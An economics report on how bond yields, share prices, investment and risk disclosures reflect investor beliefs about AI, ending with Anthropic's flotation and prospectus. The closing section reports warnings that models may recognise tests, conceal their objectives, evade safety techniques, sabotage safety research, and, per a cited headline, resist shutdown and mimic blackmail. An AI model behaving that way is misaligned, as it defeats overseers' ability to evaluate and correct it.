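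A few unusual weeks could also distort the average. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and investors tend to buy Treasuries during a banking panic. But leaving out any single date barely changed the results. Without certain combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the fall was no longer statistically significant.

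That fall also remained significant at longer maturities after the authors controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the fake dates from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences. A single coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but chance is harder to rule out with only 17 good-news releases.

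### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier in *Pricing Transformative AI*. That version covered 15 model releases in 2023 and 2024, including models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. It concluded that markets took AI's effect on growth seriously but that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about it. They published a version in September 2025 under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the economist Tyler Cowen answered the title's question with "No" on his blog.

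The 2026 version drops DeepSeek from the main sample, adds another year of releases and separates good news from bad. It still concludes that investors take transformative AI seriously, but no longer concludes that they are pessimistic. It now argues that the data are not enough to determine what investors expect from transformative AI.

The pessimistic reading comes from a simple model, close to the formula r = ρ + δ + γg, in which one typical saver determines interest rates. To leave out short-term effects, the authors looked at rates for loans that begin ten years ahead, which fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. With γ = 2, either expected growth g fell by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance δ of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or both fell by less. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter. In the 2025 version, the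 fall in δ was 0.132 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the most distant rates most, but the authors found no sign of that.

This is a strange response to good news about AI. The implied effects are too large when added up, even though some economists think AI could slow growth. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which would reduce a forecast of 2% a year to about 0.5%. If the extreme outcome instead explains the whole change in yields, its yearly chance would have fallen by 2.93 points. Investors must then have initially put that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 59% or so over 30 years. That belief alone should have added nearly three points to real interest rates, but the entire 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

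The sums leave out any news between releases that pushed yields back up. A falling chance of extinction or abundance probably can't fully explain the drop in yields around releases. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries would both be worthless after extinction, so a lower chance of extinction should raise both prices by the same percentage. But ordinary long-term Treasuries rose more, which suggests investors also expected less inflation.

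### More savings or a safer government

Good news about AI could lower yields without making anyone pessimistic about growth. In Maresca's model, workers who fear for their jobs save more. In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI raises the income of capital owners, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers who would have saved $5 billion of it to shareholders who save $40 billion of it. Savings then rise by $35 billion a year, and if part of that goes into bonds, yields fall.

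In the current version of Caballero's model, however, optimism about AI first raises the real interest rate, because building the new capital uses up savings. The rate is lower only once the capital is in place. An investor who expected this might accept a lower yield on a 20-year bond but should want a higher one on a two-year bond. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around good-news releases.

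Share prices also count against explanations in which shareholders get richer, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually over the whole period around releases. The gains could have gone to the owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were not listed at the time, but it is less clear why that would change savings across the whole economy.

In an April 2026 post, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. Tax revenue rises with the economy, while much government spending depends on other things, such as how many people turn 65. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory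 spending.

Kung and Paron calculate that if growth is 0.1 points higher, the government's debt becomes worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4%, and yields should fall by about 70 basis points. The estimate is rough, since the post's fine print gives 101 basis points for the same case. They measured a fall of 9 basis points in the 10-year yield over 15 days around 17 releases. At 70 basis points per tenth of a point, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year to explain that fall, which is a much more believable response to a new model than a large fall in expected growth. But this explanation requires the government to keep the money, and Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

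If Treasuries became safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. The extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries should have grown around good-news releases, since companies would look riskier by comparison. It grew around bad-news releases instead, although AI news may have changed how risky the companies themselves seemed.

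A government that borrows in its own currency can reduce its debts through inflation instead of defaulting, and the price of default insurance would not reflect a change in that risk. But yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower inflation risk cannot explain all of the fall. The public-finance explanation could plausibly account for a fall of this size, but there is little evidence for it.

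Besides all of these mechanisms, the demand for money to build data centres also affects yields. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect AI companies' borrowing needs to be large and persistent. A larger supply of long-term bonds would normally raise yields. AI could therefore have raised yields over the whole period even if yields fell around releases.

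### Closed and open models

Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service or its partners. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Björkegren (2026) repeated the event study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, adding releases from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

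Long-term bond yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed model release and rose by about 10 around the median open one, measured from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after it. A regression that allows for overlapping releases gives a fall of 17.6 basis points in 30-year yields for closed models and a rise of 12.8 for open ones.

The 2025 results implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. With the open models included, the average effect is close to zero and the cumulative effect is much smaller. As a very rough sum, 24 falls of 10 basis points and 23 rises of 10 basis points leave a total fall of 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. The implausibly large changes in belief also mostly disappear.

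The difference between open and closed models held up better than the rise in yields around open releases, which was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some of Björkegren's checks. The release dates also make the two effects hard to separate. OpenAI released its closed o1 model on 5 December 2024, and Meta released the open Llama 3.3 the next day. The six-week periods used for the two releases overlap almost entirely, so estimating how much each model contributed depends on data from other releases.

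If yields really do respond differently to open and closed releases, investors are reacting to more than how fast AI is improving, because Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect open and closed models to benefit different people. The second idea would fit the savings explanation, since closed models might concentrate profits among wealthy shareholders.

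He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant. The two studies' samples differ in dates and developers, and with so few releases, the choice of sample can change which pattern looks important.

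### Attention or understanding

The studies are modest evidence that some bond investors pay attention to AI. A few traders with enough money could have caused the falls in yields, and Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in Treasuries around releases. In the 2025 version, yields moved in an unusual direction but not by an unusual amount, which surprised the authors because important news should cause large moves. The ordinary size of the moves is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. If yields move by an average of 24 basis points in either direction over six weeks, a steady downward push of 12 raises that average only to about 26, a change that would be very hard to detect with 15 releases.

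There is much less evidence that investors understand AI. Yield changes would be evidence of understanding only if they were in the right direction and roughly the right size, and economists disagree about which direction is right. The correlation with Metaculus suggests that bond investors and forecasters may interpret new models similarly, but Björkegren's results cast doubt on it, and the forecasters could also be wrong.

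If yields kept falling around model releases for three years, that would be evidence that investors did not fully understand the effects of new models. Investors who knew that new models tend to lower yields would have bought bonds in advance, so yields would have moved little at the release itself. Repeated falls would mean that investors kept being surprised in the same direction, like the forecasters who repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

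The results provide almost no evidence about how investors view catastrophic risk. Yields could fall because investors thought extinction had become less likely, but they could fall just as easily because investors were thinking about savings and tax revenue and had never considered extinction.

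## What share prices say about AI profits and AI dangers

A government bond pays the same whichever AI company succeeds, but a shareholder's return depends on whether the company she invested in makes money from AI. People may pay a high price for its shares because they expect AI to create a lot of value, because they expect this company to keep a large part of that value, or because they will accept a low return. They may also want shares that would do well if AI took their jobs.

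### One price, many beliefs

If a developer is worth $1.5 trillion today and will pay its shareholders nothing for ten years, investors who want a return of 10% a year must expect it to be worth $3.9 trillion at the end of that period (1.5 × 1.1^10). If a mature company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, the developer has to be earning about $156 billion a year by then.

Investors could expect that profit because they think AI will create $520 billion of value a year and the developer will keep 30% of it, or because they think AI will create $31 trillion a year, about the size of the American economy, and the developer will keep 0.5%. Both beliefs justify the same share price, although the first describes a very successful software business and the second describes transformative AI. The required profit also depends on the discount rate, which is the return that investors want. If that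 rate were 15% instead of 10%, the developer would have to earn $243 billion a year to justify the same price.

Stronger belief in an AI boom can lower share prices. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate g and investors want a return of r, the company is worth next year's payment divided by r − g. With a payment of $10 billion, r = 8% and g = 3%, it is worth $200 billion. Suppose investors learn that AI will add five percentage points to economic growth, and the return they want rises by five points as a result. If the company's payments also grow five points faster, it is still worth $200 billion. If they grow only two points faster, its value falls to $125 billion.

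This makes it hard to interpret how share prices moved in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra had achieved AGI. On the next trading day, Roytburg reports, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, pointed out that real AGI could lower Nvidia's share price by raising interest rates. He also thought that competition might leave AI developers with profits more like Uber's and Lyft's than Google's.

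The analyst Gil Luria offered a simpler explanation, that traders sold Nvidia to buy companies that depend more on OpenAI. His explanation fits the evidence better, because Astra had hardly affected real interest rates. But traders had little reason to treat Huang's statement as news, because he sells the chips and had already declared twice that AGI had been achieved. When he did so in March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%.

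Comparing AI shares with other shares avoids part of the problem, since a higher discount rate lowers the price of both. Chip makers' shares are also a better guide to investors' expectations for AI than developers' shares, because chip makers can profit whichever developer wins. But a high price relative to other shares doesn't necessarily mean that buyers are optimistic.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

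In a model by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, people pay more for AI shares because they fear AI. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those from other companies to 1.2 times.

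Chen sets γ, which measures the household's dislike of uneven consumption, at 4. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its loss as before (1/0.75^4). AI dividends also grow to 3.2 times their old level, so a share that paid $1 before the singularity now pays $3.20, which the household values about as much as it would have valued $10 before. For other shares, the figure is just under $4. The household will therefore pay extra for AI shares in advance, much as it would pay for fire insurance.

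| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

If a singularity were impossible, AI shares and other shares would both cost about $9.50. A 1% chance of a singularity each year, or 26% over 30 years, is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as the others.

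The effect requires incomplete markets, in which people cannot buy insurance against every risk they face. Ordinary investors can only buy listed shares, so they use AI shares as a substitute for that insurance. If markets were complete, the household could buy a stake in everything that would profit from a singularity, including founders' shares and companies not yet founded. Its gains would make up for its lost income, and most of the premium on AI shares would disappear. By the same reasoning, each developer that lists should slightly reduce the premium on the others, and so should a credible government promise to compensate people who lose their income to AI.

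The risk of extinction weakens the effect because investors can't benefit from shares if they are dead. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares instead of twice as much. Fear of unemployment therefore raises the relative price of AI shares and fear of extinction lowers it, so an investor with both fears might pay about the same as one with neither.

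It is unclear how many people buy AI shares for this reason. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain that. The model also includes only one typical household, while in reality the workers who most need the insurance may have little money to invest, and wealthy investors need it less.

AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface he wrote himself that they made minor mathematical errors. One result, about when a household would rather block AI development, is correct only if one leaves out extinction risk. The share prices in the table don't depend on this result.

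### What technology companies' spending implies

Companies also reveal their beliefs by what they build, since they have little reason to build a data centre unless they expect it to pay for itself. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this reasoning to estimate how much executives think AI's productivity has increased.

Before the boom, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested about $155 billion a year. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, this was enough to maintain $620 billion of it. If AI then becomes m times as productive, the companies want m times as much equipment. Over four years they spend $155 billion on replacing old equipment in the first year, 620(m − 1) billion on expansion, and 155m billion in each of the other three years on maintaining the larger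 stock:

155 + 620(m − 1) + 465m = 2,452

The right-hand side is the companies' actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars. The solution is m ≈ 2.7, so executives are behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. If nothing else happened, this would make the American economy about 5% larger by 2030. Even that is a lot compared with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which the paper cites, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

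Wachter and Wachter's range for extra growth by 2030 runs from 5% to 58%, but only the 5% comes from the spending data. For the higher figures, they assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, because that represents the greatest uncertainty. One more jump would make the economy about 20% larger, and two would make it 58% larger. If the chance were 10% each year instead, there would be an 81% chance of no further jump.

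The estimate for the years after 2030 comes from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of its price in May 2026. If investors want a return of 8% after inflation, the earlier formula implies that they expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, which in the model means a 4% chance each year of another jump. This estimate is fragile. If investors want only 6%, the implied growth is 5%. Dividends also leave out the large amount of cash that American companies return by buying back their own shares.

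In the version of Wachter and Wachter's model where interest rates and other returns adjust to the boom, a high stock market cannot reveal how much growth investors expect. Total wealth is always 49.5 times yearly consumption, whatever people expect from AI, because faster growth raises the discount rate by just enough to cancel its effect on value.

The spending figures are better evidence, but they reflect what executives believe, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the companies that laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competition can also cause overbuilding even if everyone judges the technology correctly. If five companies each build enough to serve half the market, together they build two and a half times what the market needs. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, m ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

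These beliefs also come from very few people. According to the San Francisco Fed's Economic Letter *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), the growth in listed companies' investment came entirely from the largest firms that are positive about AI.

### Whether share prices reflect AI risks

None of this shows whether investors worry about harm from AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for such worries in newspaper coverage. Economists call a risk "priced" when shares more exposed to it earn a different return on average, usually because investors want compensation for holding them.

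Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and selected the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. A statistical program grouped these into 18 topics, and she kept the 14 that really discussed harm from AI. She then compared their vocabulary with the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. Only four categories matched any topic:

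- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

For each of these, Shen measured how strongly every share reacted to unexpected increases in coverage. Only misinformation was reliably priced. The 20% of shares that responded most positively to this news earned about 0.5% more per month than the 20% that responded most negatively, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Before the adjustment, the difference was 0.43% and could easily have been due to chance.

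Shen's "misinformation" factor also has a misleading name. It comes from a single topic about elections, politics and AI regulation, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. She interprets increases in the factor as news that makes AI policy clearer. Investors who care about this may be thinking about compliance costs and have no opinion about the dangers the rules address.

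The results are even less informative about catastrophic risk. The repository has a category for AI system safety and failures, but none of the 14 topics matched it, so Shen could not test it. One article in her sample was about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but her method could count it only under another heading. She found no reliable evidence that share prices reflected the malicious-use category, which includes autonomous weapons.

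A better classification would not fully solve this, because the method compares shares with each other. News that made extinction more likely would lower all share values by a similar percentage, and Shen's adjustment for the overall market would remove most of that drop. The method is better suited to catastrophes that people survive, such as a pandemic or a collapse of the electricity grid, because these would hurt some companies much more than others.

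### Anthropic's flotation

Until November 2026, no company whose main business was frontier AI was listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic's listing provided a share price, but also showed that changes in that price may have little to do with AI itself.

According to The Paypers, a news site about the payments industry, prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4%. Most estimates then fell to $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some investors considered $1.1 trillion.

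The largest revision therefore followed news about Anthropic's finances. It did not require a dramatic change of opinion, because in the formula from earlier, a company's value falls from $2 trillion to about $1.45 trillion if the gap between the discount rate and growth widens from 3 to 4.1 percentage points. The later revision came from a general fall in technology shares, and the estimates fell about twice as much as the index.

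Demand was still strong. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* put orders at more than $500 billion, about six times the value of the shares on offer, although investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those it had promised to staff.

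| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

The 24 November close is from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The low is from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the December close is from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

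Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported no clear cause for the drop in Anthropic's shares on 24 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions a wider fall in technology shares, rising interest rates, sales by insiders and competition from cheaper open-weight models.

The wider fall cannot fully explain how Anthropic's shares performed. On 23 November, Nvidia's shares jumped 31% because the company had reinstated Huang as chief executive. Other AI shares rallied, but Anthropic's did not. Huang strongly supports open-weight models, so investors may have thought his return was bad for Anthropic. Insider sales are a less convincing explanation. A filing that evening showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares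 worth over $280 million, but these sales appear to be part of the founders' sales in the flotation, which investors already knew about.

The recovery is no easier to explain. The share price rose 65% from its low on 25 November to its high on 3 December. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions growing revenue, a rebound in AI shares and Anthropic's expected inclusion in a group of stock indices, which would require index funds to buy its shares. Investors don't seem to have learned anything about AI in those eight days that made Anthropic worth 65% more.

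Part of the reason may be that few of its shares were for sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that the flotation consisted of 1.127 billion shares, which is about 8% of all existing shares. Many employees and early investors could not yet sell their shares. As in the earlier example of the ninety cautious investors, a fairly small group of enthusiasts can set the price if people who think it is too high have no shares to sell.

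None of the large moves clearly followed news about safety. The shares even rose on 30 November, after Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model to strengthen security and alignment. The flotation suggests that changes in investors' concern about safety mattered less than finances and the general appetite for AI shares. But it cannot show how concerned investors were to begin with, because the summer's AI hacking incidents were public well before October and even the $2 trillion estimate may have included a discount for them.

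### The bubble argument in numbers

If Anthropic's shares were priced at $74 and then $122 within eight days, at least one price was probably wrong. A wrong price alone does not show a bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) also uses "bubble" for a price that depends mostly on the hope of selling to someone else for more.

Even investors who know a share is overpriced can have good reason to hold it. Suppose its future payments are worth $60 but it costs $100, and investors want a return of 10%. The extra $40 has to grow to $44 on average over the next year. If there is a 20% chance that the bubble bursts and wipes out this extra value, it has to grow to $55 if the bubble doesn't burst. As long as investors expect that, they can buy without believing that AI will ever earn enough to justify the price.

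The best evidence for a bubble is the gap between spending and revenue. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return, so each dollar of equipment has to bring in about 40 cents a year after running costs. The five companies are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026, so that year's purchases alone have to bring in about $300 billion a year.

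Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year. Together, the two leading developers take in about $118 billion a year before costs.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the five companies have many other customers and use AI in their own products. Revenue is also growing fast. MarketBeat puts Anthropic's at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its third-quarter revenue was higher than its revenue for the first half, which counts against Hanson's claim that AI revenue has levelled off, at least for Anthropic and up to September.

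Whether Anthropic's share price is reasonable depends almost entirely on how long its rapid growth continues. At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, but only 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales. If revenue then tripled and Anthropic kept 25% of it as profit, the shares would cost about 29 times yearly profit, which is not unusual for a successful technology company. If revenue stopped growing, they would cost 88 times profit at the same profit margin. By 3 December investors were paying 46% more than the offer price, so they needed even more growth to justify the price.

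Supporters of the boom also point to Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue rose 106% in a year to $96 billion. This is good evidence that real profits support Nvidia's share price, but much weaker evidence that AI as a whole will be profitable, because Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on data centres. If those data centres turn out to be unprofitable, the companies will stop ordering from Nvidia.

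Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution, but that parts of the market are in a bubble. They think the large chip and infrastructure companies have substantial profits to support their share prices, and they worry more about unlisted model developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The numbers fit this view better than the view that all AI shares are overpriced or that none are. Wang and Chen also cite evidence that when an industry's share prices rise very sharply, a crash becomes more likely but average returns are not necessarily lower.

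## What investors are told about AI risk and what they say they expect

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers what could make them lose money, in the "risk factors" section of its prospectus and, once listed, of its annual report, the 10-K. These sections are a good record of what any investor could have known about the dangers of AI. Learning what investors believe requires surveys and forecasts, which cover market bubbles and AI benchmark scores much better than catastrophe.

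### Why the lists are long

Item 105, the rule on risk factors, requires companies to disclose their material risks. As Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues explain in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The rule therefore concerns harm to investors. If a chatbot could seriously harm a thousand people, the company has to disclose this only if it might matter to shareholders, for example because of lawsuits or lost customers.

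Leaving a material risk out of a prospectus can be very expensive. Suppose an AI accident cuts Anthropic's share price from the offer price of $83 to $60. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who could show that the prospectus had left out a material fact about this danger could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion on the 1.127 billion shares in the flotation. They would not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. A warning costs almost nothing by comparison, and hardly anyone sues a company for warning about something that never happens.

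Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of and word each one broadly enough to cover whatever goes wrong. Item 105 discourages listing risks that could apply to any company and requires a summary if the section is longer than 15 pages, but neither provision does much to keep the lists short. A vague warning doesn't always protect the company, though, because writing that something "could" happen when it already has can mislead investors.

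The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

### AI in annual reports

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in the reports for 2024, and nearly all of the increase came after 2022.

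Most companies said little about AI risk, and the average in 2024 was 2.7 sentences. About 26% of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it there without listing it as a risk. The researchers think this may mean that even companies that hardly depend on AI see significant risks in it. But law firms adding a standard paragraph about AI to every client's report would probably produce the same result.

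The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also mentioned dangers to society, particularly cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limitations of AI systems. Many warnings were generic or left out what the company was doing about the problem.

A warning is informative only if companies that face the danger give it more often than companies that don't. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies face a serious risk from AI. If 16 of those 20 warn about it, and so do 8 of the other 80, an investor who reads a company's warning can raise her estimate of the chance that it faces the risk from one in five to two in three. If all 100 companies give the warning, her estimate should stay at one in five.

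Cybersecurity warnings seem to have become less informative as more companies included them. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that warned about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC published guidance in 2011, companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. The same may be happening with AI warnings, since the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

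### Warnings compared with actual harm

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned of the harms that their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of harm, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Shen also used in her study of share prices. The main model's classifications closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

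The researchers had filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 of the incidents. Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how they were classified. In one, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned about this type of harm and did so again in its next annual report, so the incident counts as "covered". In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Neither the report before the incident nor the one after it mentioned this type of harm, so the incident counts as "missed".

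| Did the company warn about this type of harm? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Only 1% of the incidents led a company to change its risk factors in a way that referred to what had happened, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers, malfunctions and security holes, but for only 2% of cases of damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings cover the dangers companies face and leave out harm to other people. This is roughly what the law requires, so an undisclosed risk does not mean that the company broke the rules or that its lawyers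 overlooked the danger. The researchers would like companies to disclose harm to others as well, or public authorities to penalise such harm so that it becomes material to investors.

The 50% figure depends partly on how strict the comparison is. If harms are sorted into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, companies missed 42% of the incidents. If any earlier or later warning about any harm from AI counts, they still missed 26%. But even the strict comparison can be generous to companies. Almost half of the confirmed matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which an investor would have learned little more than that the AI might go wrong.

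Because the study compares warnings with past harms, it cannot test how well companies disclose the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus contains far more about such dangers. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The section is more than 70,000 words long, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and would take almost five hours to read at an ordinary speed.

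SpaceX's much shorter list of risks is unlikely to mean that its business is safer, since it also builds frontier models and has rockets and satellites to warn about. Anthropic's founders have talked about the dangers of AI for years, so leaving those dangers out of a legal document would be awkward. SpaceX also listed its shares in June, before the public learned that AI agents had hacked other companies, so Anthropic's lawyers had more recent incidents to consider.

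In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The wording they chose is somewhat detached. Anthropic refers to concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and adds that people inside the company share them. It says the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise the systems or give them a lot of autonomy.

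Anthropic's leaders are blunter elsewhere. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. An investor who knew only the quoted warnings would learn that people at Anthropic consider extinction possible, but not how likely its chief executive thinks it is.

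In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. This is a fair criticism of the filing's passages on extinction, but those on safety testing are more specific and arguably more alarming.

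In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that its models may notice when researchers are testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass, so passing is little evidence of how it will behave with customers.

According to Nolan, the version Anthropic filed in October adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models also write a large share of the company's code and do part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore sabotage the work meant to detect misalignment, or pass its flaws on to its successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*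 reports that Anthropic expects such inherited flaws to be hard to find and repair.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlights Anthropic's warning that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after customers start using it. Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at great expense. The company also warns that development could become too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard new models at all.

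On 2 November Anthropic updated this last warning. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new passage in which the company expects that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that no existing model had crossed this threshold. But Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately and might not notice a future one in time.

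At around the same time, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An investor who read both had been told about the speed of progress, but would have found it hard to decide whether the news was good or bad for her shares. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

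Anthropic also lists stranger risks. If people came to believe that Claude was sentient, the company might face questions about consent and "digital slavery". If an AI agent injures someone or releases hazardous substances, it is unclear who would be liable. An accident at another developer could also damage Anthropic by turning the public against AI or prompting sweeping regulation. Anthropic doubts that any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

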